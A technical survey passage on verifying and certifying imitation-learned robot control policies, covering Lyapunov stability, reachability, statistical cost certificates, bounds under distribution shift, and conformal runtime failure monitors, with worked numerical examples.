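A Lyapunov function proves stability without following runs step by step. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step shrinks V by at least a fixed factor, whatever the state, the system must settle at the target.

This can resolve the earlier example of two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Suppose the engineer knows that system 1 is the real one, and that the clone chooses u = −0.7y − 0.3z and v = 0. The closed loop is then

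y⁺ = 0.5y, z⁺ = −0.3y + 0.6z

If V = y² + z², its value after one step is 0.34y² − 0.36yz + 0.36z², which is never more than 0.54V. Since V falls by at least 46% per step, the loop is stable from every starting state. But the proof depends entirely on the model. In system 2, the same clone multiplies y by −1.65 at each step, so any deviation in y grows without limit.

An invariant region is a set of states that the system can never leave once inside. Lyapunov functions often provide one even when the clone makes errors. In the example, the distance from the target shrinks by a factor of √0.54, or about 0.73, per step. If action errors add at most 0.1 to the distance at each step, a run that starts within 0.38 of the target stays within 0.38. The same is true of any larger disk on which the error limit holds. But if the errors can add up to 0.5 per step, and this limit is known to hold only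 within a distance of 1, the argument fails because it needs the limit to hold out to a distance of 1.9.

Establishing such an error limit throughout the region is hard for a neural network. An alternative is to impose conditions during training that guarantee stability. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, do this for linear policies fitted to demonstrations. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, do something similar for neural networks that control a linear system. They bound the network's nonlinear parts, then train it both to match the expert and to enlarge the set of starting states from which the system is certified to return to its target.

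Engineers can also train a second network as the Lyapunov function, or as a barrier function, whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. Manganaris and colleagues warn that a function fitted to sampled runs may violate the required conditions at other states, so a solver still has to check those conditions over the whole region.

### What the tools require

| Tool | What it can prove | Policy | Sensors | Noise |
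|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Every start in a region avoids unsafe states, or reaches a goal, within a time limit | Mostly small or moderately deep networks of simple types | Usually exact state measurements | Disturbances within stated limits |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The same, against the worst disturbance | Few state dimensions, unless a network approximates the solution | Usually exact state measurements | Worst case within stated limits |
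| Lyapunov functions and invariant regions | The system settles at a target or never leaves a region, with no time limit | A limit on the network's response throughout the region | Usually exact state measurements | Small enough not to push the state out of the region |

Unbounded random noise, such as normally distributed noise, can in principle push the system almost anywhere. An engineer must then assume a limit or accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come largely from giving up some certainty in this way so that verification can scale.

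Their survey also finds that researchers have mostly used small simulations, for example of quadrotors or simplified cars, to demonstrate methods that pass sets from step to step. Verification of transformers and diffusion policies is at an early stage. Many robot manipulation policies use one of these, so the most successful cloned policies are often the hardest to verify.

### Policies that act on camera images

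No equation gives the image a camera will record in each state. Researchers therefore train a network to generate images from the state and verify the policy with this network in place of the camera.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car that has to brake before hitting an obstacle. The state has only two dimensions, distance and speed, and the images are 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to verify or falsify each one. A cell is verified if the car stops in time from every starting state in it, whatever images the stand-in can generate, and falsified if a simulation finds a failure.

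| Images and method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method decided every grayscale cell, and backward analysis accounted for more than half of the verified cells. Nearly all the undecided color cells are ones the researchers had not yet analyzed. The results also map the combinations of distance and speed from which the car can fail, which a single success rate doesn't show.

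However, the color result uses a convolutional network to estimate the distance. In 10 GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells for this network. It verified 55 for a network of similar size that used attention, the central operation of transformers, and only 10 for a larger attention network. The larger network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 meters instead of 0.38. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the most accurate network and one that a computer can verify.

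Researchers disagree about how much variation the stand-in should include. Earlier stand-ins generated an image from the state and some random numbers. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that these numbers have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow for far more images than the camera would produce. Their stand-in generates one image per state. They also tested a new way of splitting undecided cells, using CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. If a cell is undecided only because its bounds are too loose, they split it along the state dimension that most changes the policy's actions. With the same amount of computation, this left 8.18% of starts undecided, compared with 21.88% when they halved every dimension.

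Akinwande and colleagues object that using a single image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather, which are a large part of why camera policies are hard to verify. Their stand-in keeps a few adjustable inputs but ties each to a physical quantity, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. This seems to be the better compromise when lighting will vary in deployment, though it makes verification harder.

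Neither approach proves that the stand-in matches the camera. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, Akinwande and colleagues' color model scored 0.823 against new images from a driving simulator. A real camera could produce an image outside the verified set, and the proof would not apply to it.

### Designing an expert that tolerates errors

The stability results for continuous actions required an expert whose corrections make disturbances fade, which nobody can verify for a human demonstrator. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem by designing the expert themselves, as a model predictive controller. Such a controller uses a model to plan the best sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again. It can respect limits on states and actions, but planning takes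 time. In their simulated chemical reactor, the controller had to act every 0.1 seconds, but each plan took 0.71 seconds on average. A network trained to copy the controller needed 3 milliseconds.

Their procedure has six steps:

1. Check that the system can be steered so that nearby runs converge, a form of incremental stability, and calculate how strongly an action error affects the next state.
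2. Choose a tolerable action error. For the reactor this was 0.0051, about a quarter of 1% of the range of the coolant flow.
3. Design the controller to plan with a safety margin, so that errors of up to this size at every step can't push the system past its limits. The plan must end in a small region around the target where a simple linear controller can safely take over. If the conditions for that region fail, reduce the tolerable error.
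4. Train the network on the controller's actions. For the reactor, this took 1.6 million examples from a fine grid of states.
5. Simulate the network from random starts and compare its action with the controller's at every step until the run reaches the final region. A run passes if the difference never exceeds the tolerable error.
6. If too few runs pass, train again.

Step 5 measures the clone's error in the states the clone itself reaches, so it accounts for compounding error. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can lie from the true one, gives a margin of √( ln(2/0.01) / (2 · 34,980) ), or 0.87 percentage points. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of random starts therefore lead to a stable run that stays within all limits.

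This uses the data inefficiently. The exact binomial bound would certify about 99.8% from the same runs, or 99% from 459 runs if all passed. The procedure also lets the tester add runs until the check succeeds, which can raise the chance of a false certificate. That hardly matters here, because there were about 45 failures and a 1% failure rate would produce 350.

The certificate has no time limit because the linear controller can keep the system stable indefinitely once it is in the final region. Counting the simulated runs that stayed within the limits, without the comparison, would not show what happens after the simulation ends.

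The margin in step 3 was essential because with an older robust design, the tolerable error would have been at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no trained network could achieve. Even with the new design, the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer for a system with two state dimensions. It also requires an expert that can give its preferred action in every state the clone reaches, which a computer program can do tens of thousands of times but a person steering a robot arm can't.

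### Comparing a clone with the best possible cost

For linear systems, the model also gives the lowest achievable cost. Suppose a system's next state is Ax + Bu, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes deviations from the target and large actions. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimizes the total cost. It applies u = −K*x, and its total cost from the starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀. A standard equation gives the matrices K* and P.

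In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer to copy these controllers for 15 simulated systems, including robot arms, a motor and a car suspension. The transformer receives the last 13 states and the matrices Q and R but not A or B, so it has to infer the dynamics from recent motion. Separately fine-tuned copies controlled 13 more systems. None of the 9,675 test runs became unstable, and the median excess over the optimal cost was 0.022% on the training systems and 0.19% on the others.

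In a September 2026 paper with the same main title, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues turned such tests into certificates. An engineer who knows A and B could use the optimal controller instead, so the certificates are mainly interesting for a policy that must work without exact information about which system it controls.

They rest on an exact formula for the cost of the first τ steps, whatever actions the policy chooses:

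Cost = x₀ᵀPx₀ − x_τᵀPx_τ + Σ eₜᵀWeₜ

Here eₜ = uₜ + K*xₜ is the difference between the clone's action and the optimal action in the same state, and W = R + BᵀPB. The first term is the optimal total cost, and the second is the optimal controller's remaining cost from the state reached. The sum is therefore exactly the cost added by the clone's errors.

A one-dimensional system shows why. Let the next state be x + u and the cost per step x² + 2u². Then P = 2, K* = 0.5 and W = 4, and multiplying out confirms that

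x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)² − 2x² = 4 · (u + 0.5x)²

The left-hand side is the cost of the step plus the change in the optimal remaining cost. When we add up the steps, the intermediate remaining costs cancel, which leaves the formula. If the clone chooses u = −0.6x instead of −0.5x, its error is −0.1x and each state is 0.4 times the last. The errors add 0.04 · x₀² · (1 + 0.16 + 0.16² + …) to the total cost, or about 0.048 · x₀², which is 2.4% of the optimal cost of 2x₀².

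The formula assigns each run a single number, X, which is the sum of the weighted squared errors divided by the optimal cost. As in Hertneck and colleagues' validation, the errors come from states the clone reached itself. Bin Mohaya and colleagues used X as follows for each of the 28 systems:

1. They drew 200 random cases, varying each physical parameter by up to 10% and also drawing the cost matrices and the start at random. They simulated each case for 500 steps and set a threshold at the largest X they observed.
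2. They simulated 1,000 new cases and counted how many exceeded the threshold.
3. From this count, they calculated an upper limit on the probability of a violation, with the exact binomial bound.

If no run exceeds the threshold, the limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence. The limits for the 28 systems are all below 3.1%. They rise slightly, to below 3.8%, if all 28 limits must hold together with 95% confidence.

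### Valid certificates and useful ones

A low violation probability says almost nothing about the quality of the policy. If 200 calibration runs and one new run come from the same distribution, each of the 201 is equally likely to have the largest X. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold therefore averages about 0.5%, however bad the policy is. The observed violation rates do average 0.6%. Quality shows up in the threshold, which varies enormously:

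| System | Excess cost allowed by the threshold | Violations in 1,000 runs | Limit on violation probability | Median excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.00048% | 16 | 2.4% | 0.00011% | 0.00054% |
| Six-joint arm | 0.15% | 8 | 1.4% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Fluid tank | 9.6% | 10 | 1.7% | 0.23% | 130% |
| Flexible-joint robot | 24% | 3 | 0.8% | 13% | 26% |
| Segway | 600% | 1 | 0.5% | 13% | 1,500% |
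| Inverted pendulum | 1,100% | 6 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 6,200% |

The limit on the violation probability is lower for the inverted pendulum than for the suspension. The pendulum's certificate is as valid as the suspension's but close to useless, because it allows up to twelve times the optimal cost. Most of the other certificates are informative. Twenty systems have thresholds below 10%, including nine below 1%, and only the Segway and the inverted pendulum have thresholds above 100%.

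The pendulum's median excess cost was 4.4%, well below its threshold. A threshold set at the worst of 200 runs depends heavily on one bad run. An owner who can tolerate 10% excess cost would learn more if the tester fixed the threshold at 10% in advance and reported how often the clone might exceed it.

A low threshold doesn't limit how high the cost can go in runs that exceed it. In the fluid tank's certificate, the threshold is 9.6% above the optimal cost, but in the worst of the 1,000 validation runs, the clone's errors added 130%.

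The conditions favor the clone in other ways. The simulated systems are perfectly linear and free of noise, and the clone receives exact measurements of every state. For the Segway, the researchers drew starting states from only half the usual region. They also gave the clones for three of the hardest systems extra fine-tuning. The researchers made these choices before collecting the calibration and validation runs, so the choices don't invalidate the certificates, but they narrow what the certificates cover.

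### What happens after 500 steps

The certificate covers 500 steps, or ten seconds for these systems. It would extend to an unlimited run if the optimal controller took over at the end, but that controller needs a model of the system, which the transformer was meant to make unnecessary. For 24 of the systems, the median optimal cost remaining after 500 steps was below 1% of the total. Little was therefore usually left to correct, though this doesn't prove that the clone would correct it.

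Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove deterministic results that have no time limit. If the clone's action error stays below a constant throughout a large enough operating region, a Lyapunov function gives a smaller region that the system never leaves. A further formula limits how far the clone's path can stray from the optimal one. But the paper doesn't calculate the constants for any of the 28 systems, so it doesn't show that such a region exists for them. The conditions may be hard to meet, because the error constant is the sum of the network's largest possible output and the largest possible target, which the actual error can reach only if the two point in opposite directions.

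Instead, the researchers tested containment statistically for four systems, each with a two-dimensional state. For each system, they used 200 starting states to define a region and then simulated 1,000 new runs. At most five runs per system failed the check, all because they started outside the region. With 95% confidence, the probability of failure is therefore at most 1.1% for each system, but again only over 500 steps.

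AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, extended the approach in November to systems with noisy sensors that measure only part of the state. For these systems, the best controller acts on an estimate of the state calculated from all past measurements, whereas the transformer receives only the last 20. A similar cost formula holds, with the estimated state in place of the true one, but it describes a long-run average instead of a single run. In 6,300 simulated runs, the median excess was 0.4% on the training systems and 1.0% on the others after fine-tuning. The researchers leave certificates for this setting to future work. One difficulty is that a certificate would have to prove that the state doesn't grow without limit under the clone's control, which the new formula assumes.

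## Allowing for differences between test and deployment

The ice-pouring clone's certificate of 64.1% applies to tables without a second red object, because its 50 test runs used such tables. If the owner moves the arm to another kitchen, the certificate applies there only with a further assumption about how the two kitchens differ.

Test and deployment can differ in four ways, each needing a different fix. The deployment kitchen may have the tested conditions in different proportions, such as a red object in view more often. It may have a condition that nobody tested, such as a glass cup. The dynamics may change, as when the gripper pads wear smooth. A software update or a different settings file may also change the robot itself, so that the same network sends different commands to the motors.

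### Familiar conditions in new proportions

New proportions are the easiest to handle, provided the tester has certified each condition separately. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of deployment runs and has a certified success rate of Bᵢ, the overall success rate is at least

Σ wᵢ · Bᵢ

Vincent and colleagues certified 64.1% without a second red object and 3.5% with one. If a second red object is in view in 10% of runs, the certified rate is

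0.9 · 64.1% + 0.1 · 3.5% = 58.0%

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being false, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Keeping the overall confidence at 95% would require two 97.5% bounds, which would lower the result to about 56%.

The tester could instead assume that the arm always fails when a second red object is in view. This gives 0.9 · 64.1% = 57.7%, and the confidence stays at 95% because the calculation uses only one bound. The 50 runs with the red object were essential for discovering the problem, but they add almost nothing to this certificate. The same calculation works for an untested condition if the tester can put an upper limit on its share of the runs.

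An owner who requires a 60% success rate could accept the clone only if a second red object appears in at most about 6.7% of runs. If the owner has to estimate that share, the estimate needs its own bound. Suppose a red object is in view at 5 of 100 randomly chosen pouring times. With 95% confidence, the share is at most 10.2%, so the certified success rate is 57.9%. Three bounds now have to hold at once, so the joint confidence is only 85%.

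Reweighting also assumes that nothing within a condition changes between testing and deployment. The condition "no second red object" covers both bright and dark kitchens, and the arm may do much worse in the dark. The proportions of conditions in a test can also distort comparisons between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared their shirt-folding policy with a second one and found similar success rates, 72% and 80%. Either policy could have looked far better if it had been tested mostly from easy starting arrangements and the other mostly from hard ones.

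The approach works for dynamics if the tester can set them. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies simulated policies separately for nine combinations of mass and friction, with 10,000 runs each and a Bonferroni correction across the nine. With mass and friction both at 75% of normal, one car-driving policy failed in 19.3% of runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 20.3%, far above the permitted 5%. The large number of runs makes each bound tight, but the bounds don't cover masses between the tested values.

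### A worst-case allowance

If the tester doesn't know which conditions will change, a limit on the total change can replace that knowledge. The total variation distance d between the test and deployment populations is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event A:

d = max |P_test(A) − P_deploy(A)|

Suppose first that the conditions fully determine the outcome, and let A be the set of conditions in which the clone succeeds. By definition, the probability of A in deployment is at most d lower than in testing, so the success rate falls by at most d.

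If chance also plays a part, let s(x) be the probability of success in conditions x. We can imagine drawing a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each run and counting a success whenever s(x) is above t, which produces successes at the right rate. For any fixed t, the successes again form a set of conditions, whose probability falls by at most d. Averaging over t gives the same limit, so if B is a valid bound for the test population,

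success rate in deployment ≥ B − d

with the same confidence as B. For the ice-pouring clone, d = 0.05 gives 59.1% and d = 0.10 gives 54.1%. Once d reaches 0.641, the bound is vacuous. Further test runs can raise B but don't reduce the deduction. The allowance is most damaging to certificates of high reliability. If 299 runs without a failure have certified a failure rate of at most 1%, a d of 0.05 raises the limit to 6%.

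No smaller deduction is valid for every shift of size d, because the shift could consist entirely of replacing conditions where the clone always succeeds with ones where it always fails. Knowing more about the shift can raise the certified rate. For example, if 90% of runs come from the old population and 10% from an unknown one, d is at most 0.10. Deducting 0.10 gives a certified rate of 54.1%, but using the known mixture gives 57.7%, because the new runs replace a random tenth of the old ones, some of which would have failed anyway.

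The argument requires s(x) to be the same in testing and deployment. The robot must therefore run the same policy in both, and the conditions x must include friction and the cup's weight if either changes.

The distance d can also greatly overstate the harm. In the simulated tests with recolored scenes, d was 1 because the new colors put every scene outside the training population, yet three of the five clones performed about as well as before. The gap g used earlier for simulators avoids this problem by comparing scores instead of conditions, but measuring it requires running the clone. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tested bounds with such an allowance on a simulated walking robot by changing the noise in its starting position. The bounds held at their stated confidence level whenever the increase in failures stayed within the allowance.

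### Why test data can't supply the distance

Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that it is essentially impossible to calculate a useful upper limit on d from conditions recorded in test and deployment when those conditions are continuous quantities, such as cup positions. Any 95% upper bound that is valid without assumptions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the two populations are identical and the samples are enormous.

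To see why, suppose the cup positions in the new kitchen all come from a hidden list of a billion positions drawn at random from the test population. A thousand observations would look just like a thousand test positions unless a position repeated, and the chance of that is only about one in 2,000. Yet d is 1, because the positions on the list have a total probability of zero in the test population. A bound without assumptions has to allow for this case, even though no real kitchen works that way.

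Showing that two populations differ is much easier than showing that they are similar. If a red object appears in none of 100 test scenes but in 30 of 100 kitchen scenes, d must be well above zero. But a statistical test that finds no difference doesn't show that the difference is small.

Sorting conditions into a few categories makes an upper bound possible but hides changes within each category. Hore and Barber propose comparing the populations after adding the same random noise to both, which blurs fine detail. For example, two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart have a d of 0.68, which falls to 0.52 after adding noise with the same standard deviation as the curves. Data can provide an upper bound on this blurred distance without further assumptions, but the bound limits the change in success rate only if success depends smoothly on the conditions. The bound also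 becomes less informative when the data have many independent dimensions.

To estimate a distance between test and deployment, the tester needs observations from the deployment site, and someone who can collect those can often run the robot there too. Estimating the distance makes most sense when observations are easy to collect and runs are dangerous, for example when many kitchens have cameras but no robot.

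### Measuring how far conditions move

Total variation treats a cup that moves by a millimeter the same as one that moves by a meter. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the smallest average distance that conditions must move to turn one population into the other. Suppose moving a condition by one unit changes a controller's cost by at most L. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ρ, we can pair the two populations so that conditions move by at most ρ on average, and the expected cost rises by at most L · ρ.

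Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, add this allowance to a PAC-Bayes bound. For controllers drawn from a distribution P that someone tuned on N training samples, the expected deployment cost is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

average training cost + L · ρ + √( 2σ² · ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(N/δ) ) / (N − 1) )

where P₀ is the prior and σ limits how widely the cost varies between samples. The first two terms and σ² are averages over controllers drawn from P. Unlike the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, this one doesn't require a maximum possible cost.

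An earlier robust version by Majumdar and colleagues limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shift. In their example, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimeters larger in deployment than in training, a difference equal to about 41% of the robot's radius. That version adds the same allowance for every policy, whereas the allowance L · ρ is smaller for a controller that reacts less to disturbances. Tuning with L · ρ can therefore favor controllers that tolerate the shift.

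To calculate L, Herceg and Antunes assume linear dynamics with known matrices, a fixed number of steps and a linear controller. A run's cost is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on the disturbances, and L is the largest factor by which the system can magnify them. Only the disturbances, including the starting state, may shift between test and deployment, so the matrices must stay the same.

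The controller in their example regulates a position and a velocity for ten steps. Each training sample has 22 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ρ is 0.08. A shift of this size, spread equally over all 22 numbers, moves each one by 0.017, or almost a standard deviation. The total variation distance would then be about 0.95, so deducting it would leave almost nothing. When the researchers shifted the average disturbance within the allowed distance, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low for every sample size they tried. The robust bound held, and the controller tuned with it had a lower cost under the shift.

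This is a good demonstration of the method, but the tester still has to choose ρ and can't verify it before deployment. The method also doesn't directly cover a success rate, because success can change abruptly. Moving a cup one millimeter closer to the edge of a table may turn a successful pour into a fall, in which case no finite L exists.

### Correcting unexpected motion

A controller can also reduce the effect of a shift while the robot is running. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) puts an adaptive controller underneath a policy trained with TaSIL, the method described earlier that also matches how the expert's actions change with the state. The adaptive controller uses a model to predict the next motion and compares the prediction with the actual motion. It attributes the difference to forces missing from the model, smooths its estimate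 of those forces and adjusts the commands to cancel them.

The bound covers what they call the total imitation gap. This is a distance, not a difference in score. At each moment, they take the average distance between the robot's real state and the state the expert would have reached in the model, and the gap is the largest of these averages. To bound it, they introduce a third run, in which the clone acts in the model without disturbances. By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most

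ρ_policy + ρ_uncertainty

The first term bounds how far the clone strays from the expert in the model. It shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second term bounds how far the real robot strays from the clone's run in the model, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

The size of the shift is assumed to be at most a known constant Δ, meaning that the missing force in state x never exceeds Δ · √(1 + ‖x‖²). A similar limit applies to random noise, and the starting states may come from a different population. The engineer needs a model of the remaining dynamics, and the expert's control must bring nearby paths together at a known rate. Both the expert and the clone must be smooth, with known smoothness constants.

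In a simulation with four state dimensions and 20 demonstrations, the TaSIL policy on its own became unstable when the researchers added unmodeled forces and noise. With the lower controller, it stayed stable over 100 runs. The experiment compares measured gaps, so it doesn't show how tight the calculated bound is.

The theory also has difficulties. The combined bound compares the robot with the expert's runs from the training starts, not with runs from new starts. It also leaves out the model's error on the demonstrations, which would be simple to add. The lower controller can compensate for a heavier cup, but it can't correct a clone that reaches for the wrong red object, because the arm is then moving exactly as commanded.

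### How much shifts change the results

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured how an approval procedure behaves when its assumptions fail. They used reinforcement learning to train policies to control simulated papermaking and chemical plants. A "deployment contract" specifies the distribution of operating conditions, and a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios from that distribution. The procedure predicts each policy's risk, adds a margin based on its prediction errors for 500 other policies, and approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. When its assumptions hold, the procedure guarantees that a new policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved.

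Under the contract, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch between the contract and the actual conditions, and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Recalibrating repeatedly with newer data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the 10% limit, because they are shares of approved policies and the guarantee concerns all policies. Wrong approvals can rise quickly because of the 5% cutoff. If many approved policies fail in just under 5% of scenarios, a slight increase in their failure rates makes them all unsafe at once.

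*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a robot policy should abstain. Its 5% limit on violations held under moderate changes, such as a different subset of objects, but failed when noise exceeded the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a wider range than is likely in deployment, for example up to 0.20 if the expected maximum is 0.15.

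*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies on eight simulated tasks under 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. The changes include moved objects, camera faults, delayed commands and reworded instructions. The table shows success rates for five of the policies, and its last three columns cover changes made before a run.

| Policy | No change | All changes before the run | All changes during the run | Camera and observation | Execution of commands | Instructions |
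|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% | 35.7% | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 90.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 93.3% |

Across all 17 policies, changes before the run reduced the average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes during the run reduced it by 17 to 33 points. Since a success rate can't fall by more than d, an allowance of d = 0.10 would have been too small for every policy. Performance without changes also predicted robustness poorly. FastWAM was 4.5 points ahead of π₀.₅ without changes but 3.7 points behind under changes during the run.

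The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put an object moved before the run, but only 29.2% when it moved during the run. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during the run. A certificate for changes before a run therefore can't be used for changes during one, or vice versa.

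The researchers chose which changes to include and how strong to make them, so these averages don't predict the drop in any particular kitchen. But high success rates can depend on details that a tester might never think to vary. Some policies still carried out the original grasp after the researchers removed the target object, or made almost the same movements when given a meaningless instruction.

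### The same network with different settings

A robot policy usually produces numbers on a standard scale, which other software converts into physical commands. One common method uses the range of actions in a training dataset. If z is the network's output for one direction of movement, the command is

a = q₀₁ + z · (q₉₉ − q₀₁)

where q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dataset's actions. A key in a settings file determines which dataset's percentiles the software uses.

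Suppose the correct range is −5 to 5 millimeters per step, but someone copies the key for a dataset with a range of −4 to 8. An output of 0.5 should hold the arm still. With the wrong key, the network's weights and outputs are unchanged, but an output of 0.5 now moves the arm 2 millimeters at every step, or 10 centimeters in 50 steps.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested such mix-ups by replaying recorded demonstrations in simulation. In one group of tasks, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the correct key, but only 2 did with a plausible wrong one. In a second group, successes fell from 26 of 26 to none. Moving the percentiles only a quarter of the way from the correct values to the wrong ones still reduced successes to 17 of 28 and 9 of 26. The replayed commands were fixed, whereas a policy that observes the scene might correct some of these errors. The tests therefore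 show that a wrong key alone can change the outcome, but not how often a real robot would fail.

The earlier repairs don't cover this case. The kitchen is unchanged, so d is 0, but the robot is no longer running the policy that the tester certified. Software can use the formula to calculate the difference between two keys before the robot moves. A certificate should identify the exact settings and controller software as well as the network.

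The first-disagreement argument for discrete actions can also be used to check a software update that should leave behavior unchanged. The tester feeds the recorded observations from the 50 certified ice-pouring runs to the updated system, with the same random numbers, and compares its commands with the original ones. If every command matches, the two versions would differ in at most 5.8% of runs, with 95% confidence. The certified success rate then falls from 64.1% to 58.3%, at 90% joint confidence, without new runs. The two versions must also have the same timing. The check is useless if the update changes every command slightly.

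### When to test again

Vincent and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the shift, the policy has to be tested directly in the new setting. This applies when a new condition could make up a large share of the runs, when new dynamics involve contacts that no available model describes, or when a software or settings change alters the commands. More generally, if the owner can't justify a value for d, ρ or Δ, the old certificate provides no guarantee in the new setting, however many runs it was based on.

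The new runs must come from the new population, and the tester can't simply pool them with the old ones. A few runs are enough to reveal a severe problem. The shirt-folding policy failed all eight runs after the lab's reorganization, which was strong evidence of a change, because a policy that still succeeded 65% of the time would fail eight in a row only about once in 4,400 series. But eight successes would not have been enough to renew the certificate for long-run use at a high success rate, since they certify a rate of only 69%.

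Testing again before deployment also can't catch a shift that begins afterwards. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) detects such shifts during operation by comparing the costs of new runs with a PAC-Bayes bound from training.

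## Comparing a pre-deployment bound with a runtime monitor

The shift detector at the end of the previous section compares the costs of completed runs, so it can only warn about later ones. A runtime monitor checks the clone's behavior during a run and can stop the arm before any ice reaches the floor. It is meant to identify the runs that are failing, whereas a bound gives an upper limit on how often the clone fails over many runs.

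### Score, threshold and response

At every step, a monitor scores how unusual the situation is, using the latest observations, the clone's planned actions, or both. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, retreats or calls a person.

Most recent monitors learn the score from successful runs only, because failures are hard to collect and too varied to list. One common method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs then match on familiar observations but usually differ on unfamiliar ones, and the score is the size of the difference.

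### What the conformal guarantee covers

Engineers usually set the threshold by conformal calibration. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a simple version. They run the clone until they have N successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm probability α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

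k = (N + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up.

Now consider a new successful run from the same population. Its peak is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order, because nothing distinguishes the new run from the calibration runs. An alarm occurs only if the new peak is higher than the k lowest calibration peaks, which leaves N + 1 − k places. Therefore

P(alarm in a successful run) ≤ (N + 1 − k) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

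With 19 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. Because the calculation uses the peak of each run, it already accounts for the many steps at which an alarm could occur.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 19 peaks, the monitor's true false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%. To be 95% confident that this rate is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 successful runs, by the same formula that applies to 59 test runs without a failure.

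The derivation of the monitor's false-alarm guarantee doesn't involve failed runs, so the guarantee can't limit missed failures. A monitor that raises an alarm at random on 5% of runs also keeps false alarms to 5%, but it catches only 5% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) states that its guarantee concerns the recognition of successes, and that one for failures would require failure data.

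The false-alarm limit also depends on the population. If the owner moves the arm to a brighter kitchen, even successful runs may get higher scores than any calibration run.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

FAIL-Detect combines any such score with a conformal threshold that varies during a run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* to compare scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The most consistent score came from a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce values unusually far from zero.

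They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Someone who has to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

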